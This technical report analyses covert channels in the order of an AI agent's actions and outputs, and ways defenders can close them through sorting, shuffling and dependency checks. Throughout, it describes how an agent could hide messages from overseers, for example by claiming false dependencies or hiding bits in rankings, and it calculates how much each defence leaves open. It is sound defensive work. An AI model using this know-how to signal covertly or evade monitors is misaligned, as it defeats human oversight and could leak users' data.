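| Kinds of call | Bits before shuffling | Possible tallies | Bits after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 101 | 6.7 |
| 3 | 158.5 | 5,151 | 12.3 |
| 10 | 332.2 | 4.3 × 10^12 | 42.0 |

The program also has to remove anything that shows the original order. If each call carries a timestamp or a serial number, the receiver can put the calls back in the order the agent chose.

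### When some items also change

Makur (2020), in *Coding Theorems for Noisy Permutation Channels*, analysed what information survives when symbols are both shuffled and corrupted by errors. The sender encodes a message as n symbols from a fixed alphabet. Each symbol passes independently through a noisy channel that may change it into another, and a uniform random permutation then reorders the results. The model describes networks that deliver packets out of order and DNA data storage, where the molecules sit unordered in a pool. Makur shows that it makes no difference whether the errors happen before or after the shuffle.

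Shuffling slows the growth in the number of messages a sender can distinguish from exponential in n to a power of n, because the receiver has only the tallies. Makur therefore defines the rate R as log(M)/log(n), where M is the number of messages, so that M = n^R and the message carries R × log2(n) bits. The noisy permutation channel capacity is the highest value of this exponent R at which the chance of an error can approach zero as n grows, so it isn't measured in bits. For reads and searches without errors, M is n + 1 and the capacity is 1, so a sequence ten times as long carries only about 3.3 more bits.

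Errors halve this exponent. Suppose one call in ten reaches the receiver as the wrong type. If the agent makes 100 calls with a fixed number of searches, the receiver's count of searches has a standard deviation of three. The agent could still be understood about 99% of the time by using only six numbers of searches (0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100), which carry 2.6 bits instead of 6.7. In general, the count varies in proportion to √n, so only about √n of the n + 1 values remain distinguishable, and R = 1/2.

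For larger alphabets, the capacity depends on the table of error probabilities, which has one row for each symbol sent and one column for each symbol received. The table's rank is the largest number of rows of which none is a combination of the others. A symbol whose row is an even mixture of two others doesn't help the sender, because the receiver can't tell it from sending those two equally often. The formula is:

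capacity = (rank − 1)/2

Makur proved that the capacity of any such channel is at least this large. He also proved that it is exactly this large if the table is "strictly positive", meaning that every symbol has some chance of turning into every other, and has the highest rank that the numbers of useful sent and received symbols allow. For a strictly positive channel with four useful symbols at each end and a rank of three, his bounds put the capacity between 1 and 1.5.

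Tang and Polyanskiy (2021), in *Capacity of Noisy Permutation Channels*, proved that the formula is exact for all strictly positive channels, so the capacity in that example is 1. They also show that if the symbols fall into β separate groups, and errors can turn a symbol into any other in its group but never into one outside it, the capacity is (rank + β − 2)/2. In an error-free shuffle of reads and searches, each symbol is its own group, so the capacity is (2 + 2 − 2)/2 = 1, whereas the strictly positive formula would wrongly give 1/2.

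These results are about very long sequences and can mislead for short ones. If one call in 1,000 changes type, about 90% of 100-call sequences contain no errors, so the receiver can distinguish many more counts than the ten or so that the capacity of 1/2 suggests.

Feng, Lv and colleagues (2026) address this problem for strictly positive channels in *Volume-Refined Achievability and Converse Approximations for Noisy Permutation Channels*. They note that real systems often handle only hundreds or thousands of symbols. They calculate upper and lower approximations, which don't generally match, for the constant that the formula leaves out. They also prove that a sender who accepts a fixed error rate, such as 10%, gets the same exponent as one who wants almost no errors.

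A defender's shuffling program shouldn't introduce errors, so the simple tally count is the safer estimate. None of these formulas covers ten files with different names, because they assume that the alphabet's size stays fixed as the sequence grows. Makur points out that under this assumption the sender can't attach a number to each symbol.

### Shuffling too little

If a program receives calls A and B and swaps them with some fixed probability, each pair's remaining capacity equals that of a channel that flips a bit with the same probability.

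| Chance of a swap | Bits left per pair |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 |
| 10% | 0.53 |
| 25% | 0.19 |
| 40% | 0.03 |
| 50% | 0 |

At 40%, the order looks thoroughly mixed, but 1,000 pairs can still carry about 29 bits.

A program that ignores the agent's order and puts A first 90% of the time leaves no capacity, because the agent's choice has no effect on the output. This is true even though the output is far from uniform. The safest way to shuffle is therefore to discard the agent's order and draw a new one, rather than disturb the order the agent chose.

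For longer lists, Chakinala and colleagues model a game between the sender and a "jammer" who rearranges the packets. A jammer who can reorder packets freely stops the sender from communicating, so they study jammers with limited memory or limited delay. If neither side can move a packet more than one place, for example, the jammer can undo everything the sender does. They found that under many such limits, the sender needs more freedom to rearrange packets than the jammer has in order to communicate.

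An agent that can put its calls in any order has that advantage over a program that makes only a few swaps. In *Codes in Permutations and Error Correction for Rank Modulation*, Barg and Mazumdar (2009) calculated how much information such a sender can preserve. They studied flash memory, which can store data in the ranking of its cells by electric charge. As the charges drift, cells with neighbouring ranks can swap positions in the ranking.

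An error-correcting code for permutations uses only orders that are far enough apart for the receiver to identify the original after the items have been partly shuffled. To correct any t swaps of neighbouring items, every two orders in the code must be at least 2t + 1 such swaps apart. ABC and CBA are three swaps apart, so a code that uses only those two orders can correct one swap.

For ten items and one swap, the largest possible code contains between 181,440 and 362,880 orders, so it carries between 17.5 and 18.5 bits, compared with 21.8 when nobody interferes. For 99 items and any ten swaps, Barg and Mazumdar's bound guarantees a code that carries at least 445 of the original 518 bits. In *Constructions of Rank Modulation Codes* (2011), Mazumdar, Barg and Zémor later built codes for this purpose from ordinary error-correcting codes. With n items and t swaps, their construction divides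 the number of messages by roughly (log2(n!))^t, which for 100 items is a loss of about nine bits per swap.

Barg and Mazumdar also found that, as lists get longer, the share of log2(n!) that remains usable depends on how fast the distance between the code's orders has to grow with n. That distance determines how many swaps the code can correct.

| Distance grows in proportion to | Share of log2(n!) that survives |
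|---|---|
| n | All |
| n^1.5 | Half |
| n^2 | None |

"None" here means a share that shrinks toward zero, and the number of bits itself can still grow in proportion to n.

The first row is the discouraging one for a defender, because a program that moves each item a few places on average removes almost none of the channel's capacity when the list is long enough. Such a program makes a number of swaps proportional to n. To remove more than a fixed share of the capacity, the number of swaps has to grow almost as fast as in a complete shuffle, which puts n(n − 1)/4 pairs out of order on average. Ten swaps therefore barely change the order of a 100-item list, where a complete shuffle puts an average of 2,475 pairs out of order.

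The codes work against any choice of swaps, so they also work against random ones. But the limits on the sender apply only if the message must always get through. If a program could make any 1,238 swaps in a list of 100 items, one of Barg and Mazumdar's bounds would limit a sender who needs that guarantee to 1,238 messages, or 10.3 bits. A sender that accepts occasional errors might be able to send more than that despite 1,238 random swaps. Since a complete shuffle takes a computer almost no extra work, a defender has little reason to rely on a partial one.

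### Random orders that respect dependencies

An unrestricted shuffle could put "edit A" before "read A". One remedy is to shuffle repeatedly until the order is valid. In the seven-action task with three files, one order in 56 is valid, so this takes 56 attempts on average. With ten files, the average is 21,504.

It is much faster to build a valid order one step at a time by choosing at random among the actions whose prerequisites are done. However, the valid orders aren't all equally likely, just as when an agent picks evenly among its open actions. In the earlier example, C has to come before A, and B can go anywhere, so the program is equally likely to start with B or C. Only one order starts with B, but two start with C, so the order B, C, A comes up twice as often as either of the others.

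| Order | Probability when choosing evenly at each step | Uniform probability |
|---|---|---|
| BCA | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| CAB | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| CBA | 1/4 | 1/3 |

To make the orders equally likely, the program has to start with C two thirds of the time. In a larger task, most of the computation goes into counting the valid orders that follow each choice. After that, generating each random order takes only a few operations per action.

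When a task is too long for exact counting, the program can make random swaps of neighbouring actions instead. Bubley and Dyer proved in 1999 that a version of this method gets close to a uniform distribution within a number of steps proportional to n³ log(n), where n is the number of actions. For 50 actions, that is roughly half a million steps, ignoring a constant factor.

A defender who only wants to close the channel doesn't need a uniform shuffle, only one whose distribution doesn't depend on the order the agent chose. Choosing evenly at each step produces BCA half the time whatever the agent chose, so the receiver learns nothing about that choice. Sorting also works, because it always produces the same order. Uniformity becomes useful if someone also wants to use the shuffled runs to test whether order affects the result.

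The order a shuffle starts from matters more than whether the shuffle is uniform. Part of the signal survives if the program makes random swaps in the agent's own order and stops too early, but none survives if the program sorts the items first, even if it then makes only one random swap.

Sorting the items before shuffling them also protects against leaked random numbers. Suppose the program instead applies a secret random permutation directly to the agent's order. A receiver who later learns the permutation can reverse it and recover the whole signal. If the program sorted the items first, reversing the permutation gives only the sorted list. In either case, the agent must not control the random numbers, or it can choose the delivered order. It shouldn't be able to predict them either, because it could then wait for a draw that suits its message.

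### How browsers shuffle TLS extensions

Web browsers already shuffle a list every time they open an encrypted connection, though not to stop covert channels. The encryption protocol, TLS, begins with a ClientHello message, in which the browser lists the optional features, or extensions, it supports. Extensions can come in any order, except that pre_shared_key must be last if present.

Chrome used to send its TLS extensions in a fixed order. Adrian (2022), in *Intent to Ship*, a proposal to Chrome's developers, warned that server programmers could recognize Chrome by this order and assume that it would always behave in a particular way, so later changes to Chrome might break their servers. A random order would stop programmers from relying on such details. Catanzaro (2023), in *ClientHello extension permutation*, gives a different reason for randomizing the order, which is to make the browser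 harder to identify. By then NSS, the encryption library that Firefox uses, had begun to randomize the order of its extensions too.

*Add an option to permute ClientHello extension order* contains the shuffling code for BoringSSL, Google's encryption library. The program starts with a fixed table of extensions and works from the last position to the first, swapping each entry with one chosen at random from those at or before it. The random numbers come from the library's cryptographic generator. All orders are almost equally likely, with a tiny bias because the 2^32 possible random values don't always divide evenly among the choices. Some other parts of the protocol depend on extension order, so the program picks one order per connection and keeps it if the browser has to send a second ClientHello.

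The change immediately affected JA3, a widely used method for identifying the software behind a connection. JA3 combines several features of the ClientHello, including the extensions in the order sent, into a short fingerprint. *A first look at Chrome's TLS ClientHello permutation in the wild*, from the content delivery company Fastly, puts the number of possible orders at nearly 15!, or about 10^12, so almost every new connection gets a different fingerprint. From 20 January 2023, Fastly saw a sharp drop in the share of Chrome connections with the fingerprint that had been most common before the change.

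The designers of JA4, JA3's successor, responded by sorting the extensions before computing the fingerprint. Cloudflare's *Advancing Threat Intelligence* says that one part of a JA4 fingerprint is a hash of the sorted extensions and the signature methods the client supports. Sorting gave Chrome fixed values again, and APNIC's *JA4+ network fingerprinting* (2023) lists separate values for a first connection and a reconnection. Cloudflare's *JA3/JA4 fingerprint* documentation, updated in August 2026, still presents sorting as JA4's improvement over JA3.

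Chrome's shuffle removed the information in the order of the extensions. But the set of extensions also identifies the browser, and shuffling can't hide the set. An observer can recover it by sorting the list, just as the receiver of 100 shuffled reads and searches can still count the searches.

### Choosing between shuffling and sorting

| | Sorting | Shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Who can verify it | Anyone with the delivered items and the public rule | Only someone who can check how the program drew the order |
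| Trusted randomness | Not needed | Needed for every draw |
| Delay | Must wait for all items to close the channel fully | The same |
| Reproducibility | The same items always give the same order | The order changes unless someone saves the random numbers |
| Later processing | Programs may come to rely on the fixed order | Programs that rely on a fixed order may fail |

The biggest difference between a shuffled order and a fixed one is that shuffling is harder to verify. BoringSSL's automated test checks only that the order of extensions changes between connections, and it fails only if 14 further connections all repeat the first order. With at least five extensions, two random orders match with probability at most 1/120, so a correct program would fail by chance less than once in 2^96 runs. But a malicious program that chose a new order each time to carry a message would also pass. With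 15! possible orders, it could send about 40 bits per connection, and an encrypted message would look random to anyone watching. This problem led Atlas to prefer a fixed rule for Bitcoin wallets.

If the program can't wait for all the items, shuffling can leak less than sorting. Suppose the agent reads three files, A, B and C, and the program can hold only two of the requests at a time. A sorter releases the alphabetically first of the two it holds. The server then gets BAC if the agent requested A last and ABC otherwise, so the agent can send one bit. If the program instead releases one of the two at random, the server can infer only that the first file it gets wasn't the agent's last request, so the order carries at most log2(3) − 1 ≈ 0.58 bits.

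Random order can also cause problems for whatever reads the list. Adrian expected that some network equipment might depend on Chrome's old order, and planned a slow rollout. Hancke (2023), in *Intent to Ship*, proposed the same change for the connections that browsers use for video calls, and warned that equipment might rely on one of the extensions being in a certain position. An agent's list may go to another language model, whose answer can change with the order. In that case, sorting always favours the same items, while shuffling spreads the effect across items but makes a failed run harder to repeat.

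For most agent logs and tool calls, sorting is the better default, because an auditor can check every output without trusting the program that produced it. Shuffling makes more sense when the defender controls the random numbers and wants to keep other programs from depending on a fixed order.

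## When does order carry real meaning, and what can be done then?

Sorting and shuffling are safe only if the order makes no difference to the task. If an agent ranks ten job candidates and a program alphabetizes the list before the user sees it, the program removes any message hidden in the order but also destroys the ranking. A defender therefore has to know which parts of an order matter to the task before changing any of them.

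### Five reasons why order matters

| Why the order matters | Agent example | Effect of changing the order |
|---|---|---|
| One action uses another's result | Look up an artist's ID, then follow the artist | The second call lacks its input |
| Both actions touch the same data | Change a price in a file, then copy it to a web page | The page shows the old price |
| The order is the content | Rank candidates, list preferences, write instructions or show screenshots in time order | The reader gets a different answer |
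| An outside system reacts to the order | Request the last free meeting room for Alice, then for Bob | Bob gets the room |
| The order is a safety measure | Back up a database before deleting records | Nobody can undo a mistaken deletion |

It is easiest to see that order matters when one action needs another's result. *In-N-Out* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2025) gives the example of an agent asked to follow every dance-music artist on Spotify with at least 1,000 followers. The agent can't follow anyone until other calls have returned an access token and the artists' IDs.

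Dependencies through shared data are harder to notice because both orders may run without an error. In *CoAgent*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran two agents on the same group of online services. Agent A repaired services that used a faulty software image, while agent B created a trial copy of one of them. B read the service's image before A repaired it, and A listed the services before B's copy existed. Both agents reported success, but the copy had the faulty image. The copy would have had the good image if either agent had finished before the other started, so the two tasks could run in either order, but their steps could not be freely mixed.

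Order dependencies created by safety measures can be the hardest to notice, because these measures often make no difference when everything goes well. If an agent sends an email before asking for approval, and the answer is yes, the email is the same as if it had asked first. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2025) count this kind of check as a dependency in *Tool Graph Retriever*. In their example, a login tool depends on a tool that validates the username and password.

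### Comparing what actions read and write

Bernstein (1966), in *Analysis of Programs for Parallel Processing*, gave conditions under which two successive parts of a program can run in parallel and still produce the same results. Let R1 and W1 be the sets of things that action 1 reads and writes, and R2 and W2 the same for action 2. The conditions are:

- W1 ∩ R2 = ∅ (action 2 reads nothing that action 1 writes)
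- R1 ∩ W2 = ∅ (action 1 reads nothing that action 2 writes)
- W1 ∩ W2 = ∅ (the actions write nothing in common).

The actions may read the same things. If all three conditions hold, the actions commute.

Consider three file edits:

| Edit | Reads | Writes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct a spelling mistake in the guide | Guide | Guide |
| Change the time limit in the settings from 30 to 60 seconds | Settings | Settings |
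| Copy the time limit from the settings into the manual | Settings, manual | Manual |

Correcting the spelling and changing the time limit commute because they involve different files. Changing the time limit and copying it into the manual don't commute, because the change writes to the settings and the copying reads from them. The manual will contain a limit of 60 seconds if the agent changes the setting before copying it, and 30 seconds if it copies first. Bernstein's conditions show that this order matters, but someone still has to decide which order is right.

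The answer also depends on how finely the defender divides the data. Two spelling corrections in different paragraphs of the guide conflict if the defender compares file names, but not if the defender compares paragraphs.

Agents read so much that a strict comparison finds too many conflicts. Lyu and colleagues note that agents search entire code repositories, so one search can conflict with every later edit. Most of these overlaps are harmless. For example, a new line in a log file rarely affects the plan of an agent that happened to scan the file. Lyu and colleagues let the agent judge whether a change matters, and a cheap model misjudged this in 5% of trials. Letting the agent judge helps avoid mistakes, but an agent that wanted to signal through the order of its actions could claim that a dependency was real.

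Bernstein's conditions are also hard to apply to agents because each tool result goes into the model's context, the text on which it bases its next decision. If the context counts as shared data, every call writes to it and no two calls meet the conditions. A defender can leave the context out of the comparison, but the order of two file reads might still affect the model even when it makes no difference on the server. When the reads happen in parallel, the scaffold can reduce this problem by always giving the results to the model in the same order.

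### Actions that commute despite sharing data

Bernstein's conditions are sufficient but not necessary for two actions to be safely reordered. If a counter stands at 10 and an agent adds 5 and then 3, both actions read and write the counter, so they fail the conditions, but the total is 18 in either order. Ten different additions have 10! possible orders, so their order could carry 21.8 bits. A sorter that compared only reads and writes would leave all of those bits in place.

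The University of Utah's *CS4230 L6notes* describe the general case, called a reduction, in which a program combines many values into one. The notes allow reordering if the operation is associative, meaning that the grouping doesn't matter. The operation must also be commutative if the values themselves change order. For example, joining text is associative but not commutative, because "back" and "up" make "backup" in one order and "upback" in the other.

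Whether two actions commute can depend on what else the defender counts as part of the result:

- If each addition returns the new total, the agent sees 15 and then 18 in one order, and 13 and then 18 in the other.
- If an account holds 30 dollars, a deposit of 50 followed by a withdrawal of 60 succeeds, but the bank may refuse the withdrawal if it comes first.
- If two agents add entries to a shared log, the log contains the same entries either way, so the additions commute only if the order of the log has no meaning.

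Order matters when one action replaces a value and another adds to it. Setting a counter to zero and then adding 5 gives 5, but the reverse order gives zero. Lyu and colleagues point out that some data structures allow only operations that commute, meaning they give the same result in any order, but that these structures have limited use because most business operations don't commute.

A rule based only on the type of tool can therefore go wrong. *TraceAegis* places tools in levels and assumes that tools on the same level can be interchanged without affecting the outcome. This is reasonable for two searches, but it would fail for two tools that replace the same customer's address.

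### Testing by shuffling

When it isn't clear what an action reads and writes, a defender can run the task in several valid orders and compare the results. Programmers check software builds in a similar way. A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source code in the same way gets exactly the same program. A build can fail this test by accident if its output depends on the order in which the computer lists the files in a directory.

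That order may not change when a programmer builds the program twice on one machine, so the problem can stay hidden. Vigier (2013), in *Tor project automation work*, suggested returning the files in random order to make two builds more likely to differ. The tool disorderfs now does this by adding a layer over an existing directory. *using disorderfs to build packages*, a 2015 message to the project's mailing list, suggests using the tool only for the second build and comparing the result with the first.

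Debian's *DISORDERFS(1)* manual lists options to shuffle, reverse or sort the files. Reversing is the default and a good test, because one normal run and one reversed run put every pair of files in both orders. A random shuffle leaves any given pair in its original order half the time. With ten files and ten shuffled runs, there is up to a 4.4% chance that at least one of the 45 pairs never changes order.

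An agent's reversed order must also respect the dependencies. In the task with three reads, three edits and a final test run, the agent could read and edit A, then B, then C in one run, and C, then B, then A in another. Together, these runs cover both orders of all 12 pairs of actions that are free to swap.

The programming language Go changes the order of map entries during normal use. Maps store values under keys and have no defined order. Go's documentation, quoted in *why are iterations over maps random*, says programmers had begun to rely on the stable order in early versions, which caused bugs when they moved programs between implementations. Since Go 1.0, the order has varied from one loop to the next, so a program that depends on it is more likely to fail while its author is testing it.

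### What a passed test doesn't prove

A test can pass because it tried too few orders. Around the release of Go 1.3, a programmer reported on Go's issue tracker seeing only two of the 362,880 possible orders for a map with nine elements. One of Go's developers expected a planned fix to allow at most eight. The same developer explained in a bug report by remyoudompheng that the goal was only enough randomness to stop people from depending on the order. Testing a sequence and its reverse can also miss faults. B is in the middle of both ABC and CBA, so both runs would miss a fault that appears only when B comes first.

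Whether a test reveals that order matters also depends on its inputs. If a payment tool gets only valid account numbers during testing, the result is the same whether the agent checks the number before or after paying. The tester has to include an invalid number to find the dependency.

The defender must also compare every outcome that matters, because two runs can leave identical files but send a customer the cancellation notice and the replacement order in different sequences.

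Because a language model's output varies, two complete runs can differ even with the same order of actions. The defender can avoid this by replaying a recorded set of tool calls in a new order, without asking the model to decide again. This tests the effect on files and databases, but not on the model's later decisions. To test those, the defender has to run each order many times and compare how often each result occurs. Either test should use a copy of the system if the actions can cause damage, though Lyu and colleagues point out that some live databases and server clusters can't be copied.

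### Missed and invented dependencies

A defender can overlook a real dependency or assume one that doesn't exist. Suppose an agent saves a backup (S), deletes old records (D) and reads an unrelated price list (R). The backup has to come before the deletion, but the agent can read the price list at any time. That leaves three valid orders (RSD, SRD and SDR), which can carry 1.58 bits.

A sorter keeps the agent's order for any pair that it treats as dependent, and otherwise puts the actions in alphabetical order:

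| Pairs the sorter treats as dependent | RSD becomes | SRD becomes | SDR becomes | Bits left | Does the task work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S and D (correct) | RSD | RSD | RSD | 0 | Yes |
| None (missed dependency) | DRS | DRS | DRS | 0 | No, it deletes before backing up |
| S and D, R and D (invented dependency) | RSD | RSD | SDR | 1 | Yes |

Missing the real dependency closes the channel but loses the records. Inventing a dependency does no harm to the task, but the receiver can still tell whether the agent read the price list before or after the deletion. Each invented dependency leaks at most one bit, because it can reveal only which of two actions came first. A defender who is unsure whether a destructive action depends on another action should usually assume it does and accept the extra bit.

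The bit remains because the sorter takes the direction from the agent. If the defender instead required every agent to read the price list before deleting anything, all three orders would become RSD and the channel would close. But this rule could block a task in which the agent learns only after the deletion that it needs the price list.

In *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Systems*, Khan (2026) found a missed dependency of this kind in LangGraph, a popular framework for building agents. When a model requests several calls in one turn, LangGraph's standard component starts them all at once. Khan gave three models a five-step task: create a database, set up its structure, fill it with data, build a search index and send live traffic to it. The models wrote their calls in the correct order, but the fastest call finished first,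 and LangGraph sent live traffic to a database that didn't exist yet.

The outcome depended on how each model grouped its calls. GPT-4o mini put several calls in one turn in all 30 trials, and the effects happened out of order in 22 of them. Llama 3.2 grouped calls in three trials, and the effects were out of order in two. Claude Haiku 4.5 always made one call at a time, and its effects were never out of order. The tools and their delays were simulated, so these figures don't show how often such failures happen in practice.

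An auditor reading the conversation would have missed the fault, because LangGraph returned the results in the order of the requests even when the effects happened in a different order. A shuffle test that relied on natural delays could also have missed it, because nothing happened out of order when Khan gave all the tools the same delay.

Khan's solution was to run the calls one at a time in the order the model wrote them, which removed the problem in all 33 turns with several calls. This protects the task but doesn't close an ordering channel, because the agent still chooses the order. That choice makes no difference for the five database steps, which have only one valid order, but five independent calls would still leave a channel of 6.9 bits.

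### How accurately can software find dependencies?

Even experts disagree about dependencies. For *In-N-Out*, two experienced developers read the documentation of hundreds of API functions and judged whether one function's output could serve as another's input reliably, only sometimes, or not at all. They initially disagreed on 19% of 48,757 input-output pairs in a collection called AppWorld and 28% of 3,066 pairs in another called NESTful.

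Lee and colleagues then tested language models on 300 pairs from each collection. Guessing would give 33%.

| Model | NESTful | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 70.0% | 47.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 57.3% | 50.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, trained on the other collection | 74.3% | 66.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, trained on the same collection | 76.3% | 94.7% |

The test was hard because earlier filters had removed the obviously unrelated pairs. These models are also old, and newer ones may do better. But the gap between the last two rows suggests that a defender can't assume a model trained on one set of tools will work equally well on another.

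In AppWorld, the version trained on the other collection missed 46% of the reliable links between functions from different apps. In NESTful, it classed 48% of unrelated pairs within the same subject area as reliable links.

A possible link isn't necessarily a dependency in a particular run. In AppWorld, a function can get its inputs from 32 others on average, but an agent may need only one or two of them. *AgentFlow* (2026), which builds graphs from the code of agent programs, likewise describes its graphs as showing possible dependencies, not those of a single run.

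Gao and colleagues trained a small classifier to decide whether one tool depends on another. On a test set of 620 pairs, its precision (the share of reported dependencies that are real) was 0.893, and its recall (the share of real dependencies it finds) was 0.760. The reported F1 score of 0.817 is slightly lower than these two numbers would give, so the precision and recall are probably averages that include the pairs with no dependency. In that case, the recall for real dependencies could be lower than 0.760.

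Even at 76%, sorting the actions in a task with ten dependencies would be risky. If the classifier's errors were independent, it would find all ten dependencies only 6% of the time.

*ParaAgent* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used language models to build a much larger graph, covering 50,011 tools. Three models voted on each pair of tools, and a fourth broke ties. The graph has 43,087 required dependencies and 104,416 "soft" ones, where one order is usual but not necessary. A sorter that enforced both kinds would have 3.4 times as many restrictions as it needed, and each unnecessary one could leave some channel capacity open.

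Language models can also find dependencies from an agent program's source code. *From Noisy Traces to Root Causes* (2026) reports that even the weakest model tested found the core dependencies and added only about 10% incorrect ones. The purpose was to diagnose and improve agents, and errors matter less there than in a sorter that handles deletions.

*GOAT* (2025) starts with too many links between functions and removes the implausible ones in stages, leaving the most demanding checks for last. In those final checks, a model runs one function and tests whether its output fits another function's input. Starting with too many links makes sense for a defender who worries more about missed dependencies than about false ones. But Lee and colleagues warn that a successful run doesn't prove that two functions belong together, because a value can have the right format and the wrong meaning.

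An ordinary trace doesn't record which earlier information the agent relied on. In *GRADE*, Zhao (2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a price, holds a reservation and then confirms it. The confirmation is valid only if the price is still current, but the trace just shows three steps in order. Zhao labels each dependency as observed in the trace, declared through extra logging, or inferred from an assumption. Even an observed dependency shows only that two steps used the same resource, not that one relied on the other.

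A defender could use those labels to decide how much to trust each part of a graph, and perhaps ask a person to check the inferred links that involve destructive actions. No one seems to have measured how often agents' tasks still work after a sorter reorders their actions using any of these graphs.

### What to do when the order has to stay

If the defender can't sort or shuffle an order without losing something important, there are still ways to reduce what it can carry.

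**A program can show the order only to those who need it.** A user may need a full ranking of ten products, while the shop that supplies them needs only the set of products to deliver. The program can send the shop an alphabetical list. If the user needs only the three best products and doesn't care about their order, an alphabetical list of those three can carry at most log2(120) = 6.9 bits, compared with 21.8 for the full ranking.

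*Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (2026) tested a similar restriction on the content of messages. One agent told another which of 16 routes to use, and the wording of the message could reveal a private bit. A program replaced each valid message with a standard one that gave only the route, and each invalid message with a rejection. An observer's success at recovering the private bit fell from 100% to 49.95%, about what guessing would give, while routing accuracy stayed at 98.6%. An agent willing to choose the wrong routes could still use the 17 possible messages to send up to 4.1 bits.

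**Something other than the agent can choose the order.** *Kairos* (2026) describes a monitor outside the agent that controls when each of the agent's effects reaches the outside world. Such a monitor could also choose the order of those effects. Lyu and colleagues' system sets the order of several agents when they start, then undoes and repeats any changes that happen out of order. The final state follows the chosen order, but changes take effect immediately, so someone watching the live system may still see the order in which the agents first made them.

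When several requests compete for the same thing, the defender can set a rule for who gets it. *Auditing Action Settlement in LLM Agent Environments* (2026) notes that handling requests in order of arrival can change who gets access even if everyone's intentions stay the same. Rejecting all conflicting requests removes this effect but can prevent useful work. For the last meeting room, a rule based on meeting size would avoid both problems, as long as the agent can't choose the sizes.

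A ranking needs the same protection. If the agent scores each candidate and another program sorts them by score, the agent still controls the order. The scores have to come from data or a process that the agent can't influence.

**The agent can be asked for a reason that someone can check.** An auditor can easily check that a list runs from the cheapest flight to the most expensive, with ties in alphabetical order. The user should choose the criterion in advance, because an agent that can choose among eight criteria, each producing a different order, can send three bits and still have a valid explanation for every list. For screenshots, a trusted program can record when it took each one, much as a trusted program signs the image sequences that Metere's monitor leaves in order.

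**Limiting the remaining bits.** Suppose an agent ranks ten candidates who are close in quality. The evidence supports five pairs, ordered from best to worst, but doesn't show which person in each pair is better. The agent can swap the two candidates in any pair without making the ranking less defensible. Five independent swaps give 2^5 = 32 orders, or 5 bits.

An auditor who checks the order of the five pairs removes 16.8 of the original 21.8 bits. Checking the reasons more carefully won't remove the remaining 5 bits, because there is no evidence for the order within each pair. If neighbouring candidates are hard to separate throughout the list, the capacity rises to 6.5 bits, because each of the ten items can then move at most one place.

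The defender can give up some detail to reduce the capacity further:

| What the user sees | Bits left |
|---|---|
| All ten candidates in ranked order | 5 |
| The top five in ranked order | 3 |
| Five tied pairs, each in alphabetical order | 0 |

In the top five, two of the three bits come from the order within the first two pairs, and the third from which member of the next pair gets fifth place. The tied pairs carry no bits only if someone other than the agent decides who is tied, and the user then gets no help choosing between the two people in a pair.

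If the user needs all ten places, the defender can limit how many lists each receiver gets. At five bits per list, 26 lists are enough to send a 128-bit encryption key, and a limit of 50 bits allows ten lists.
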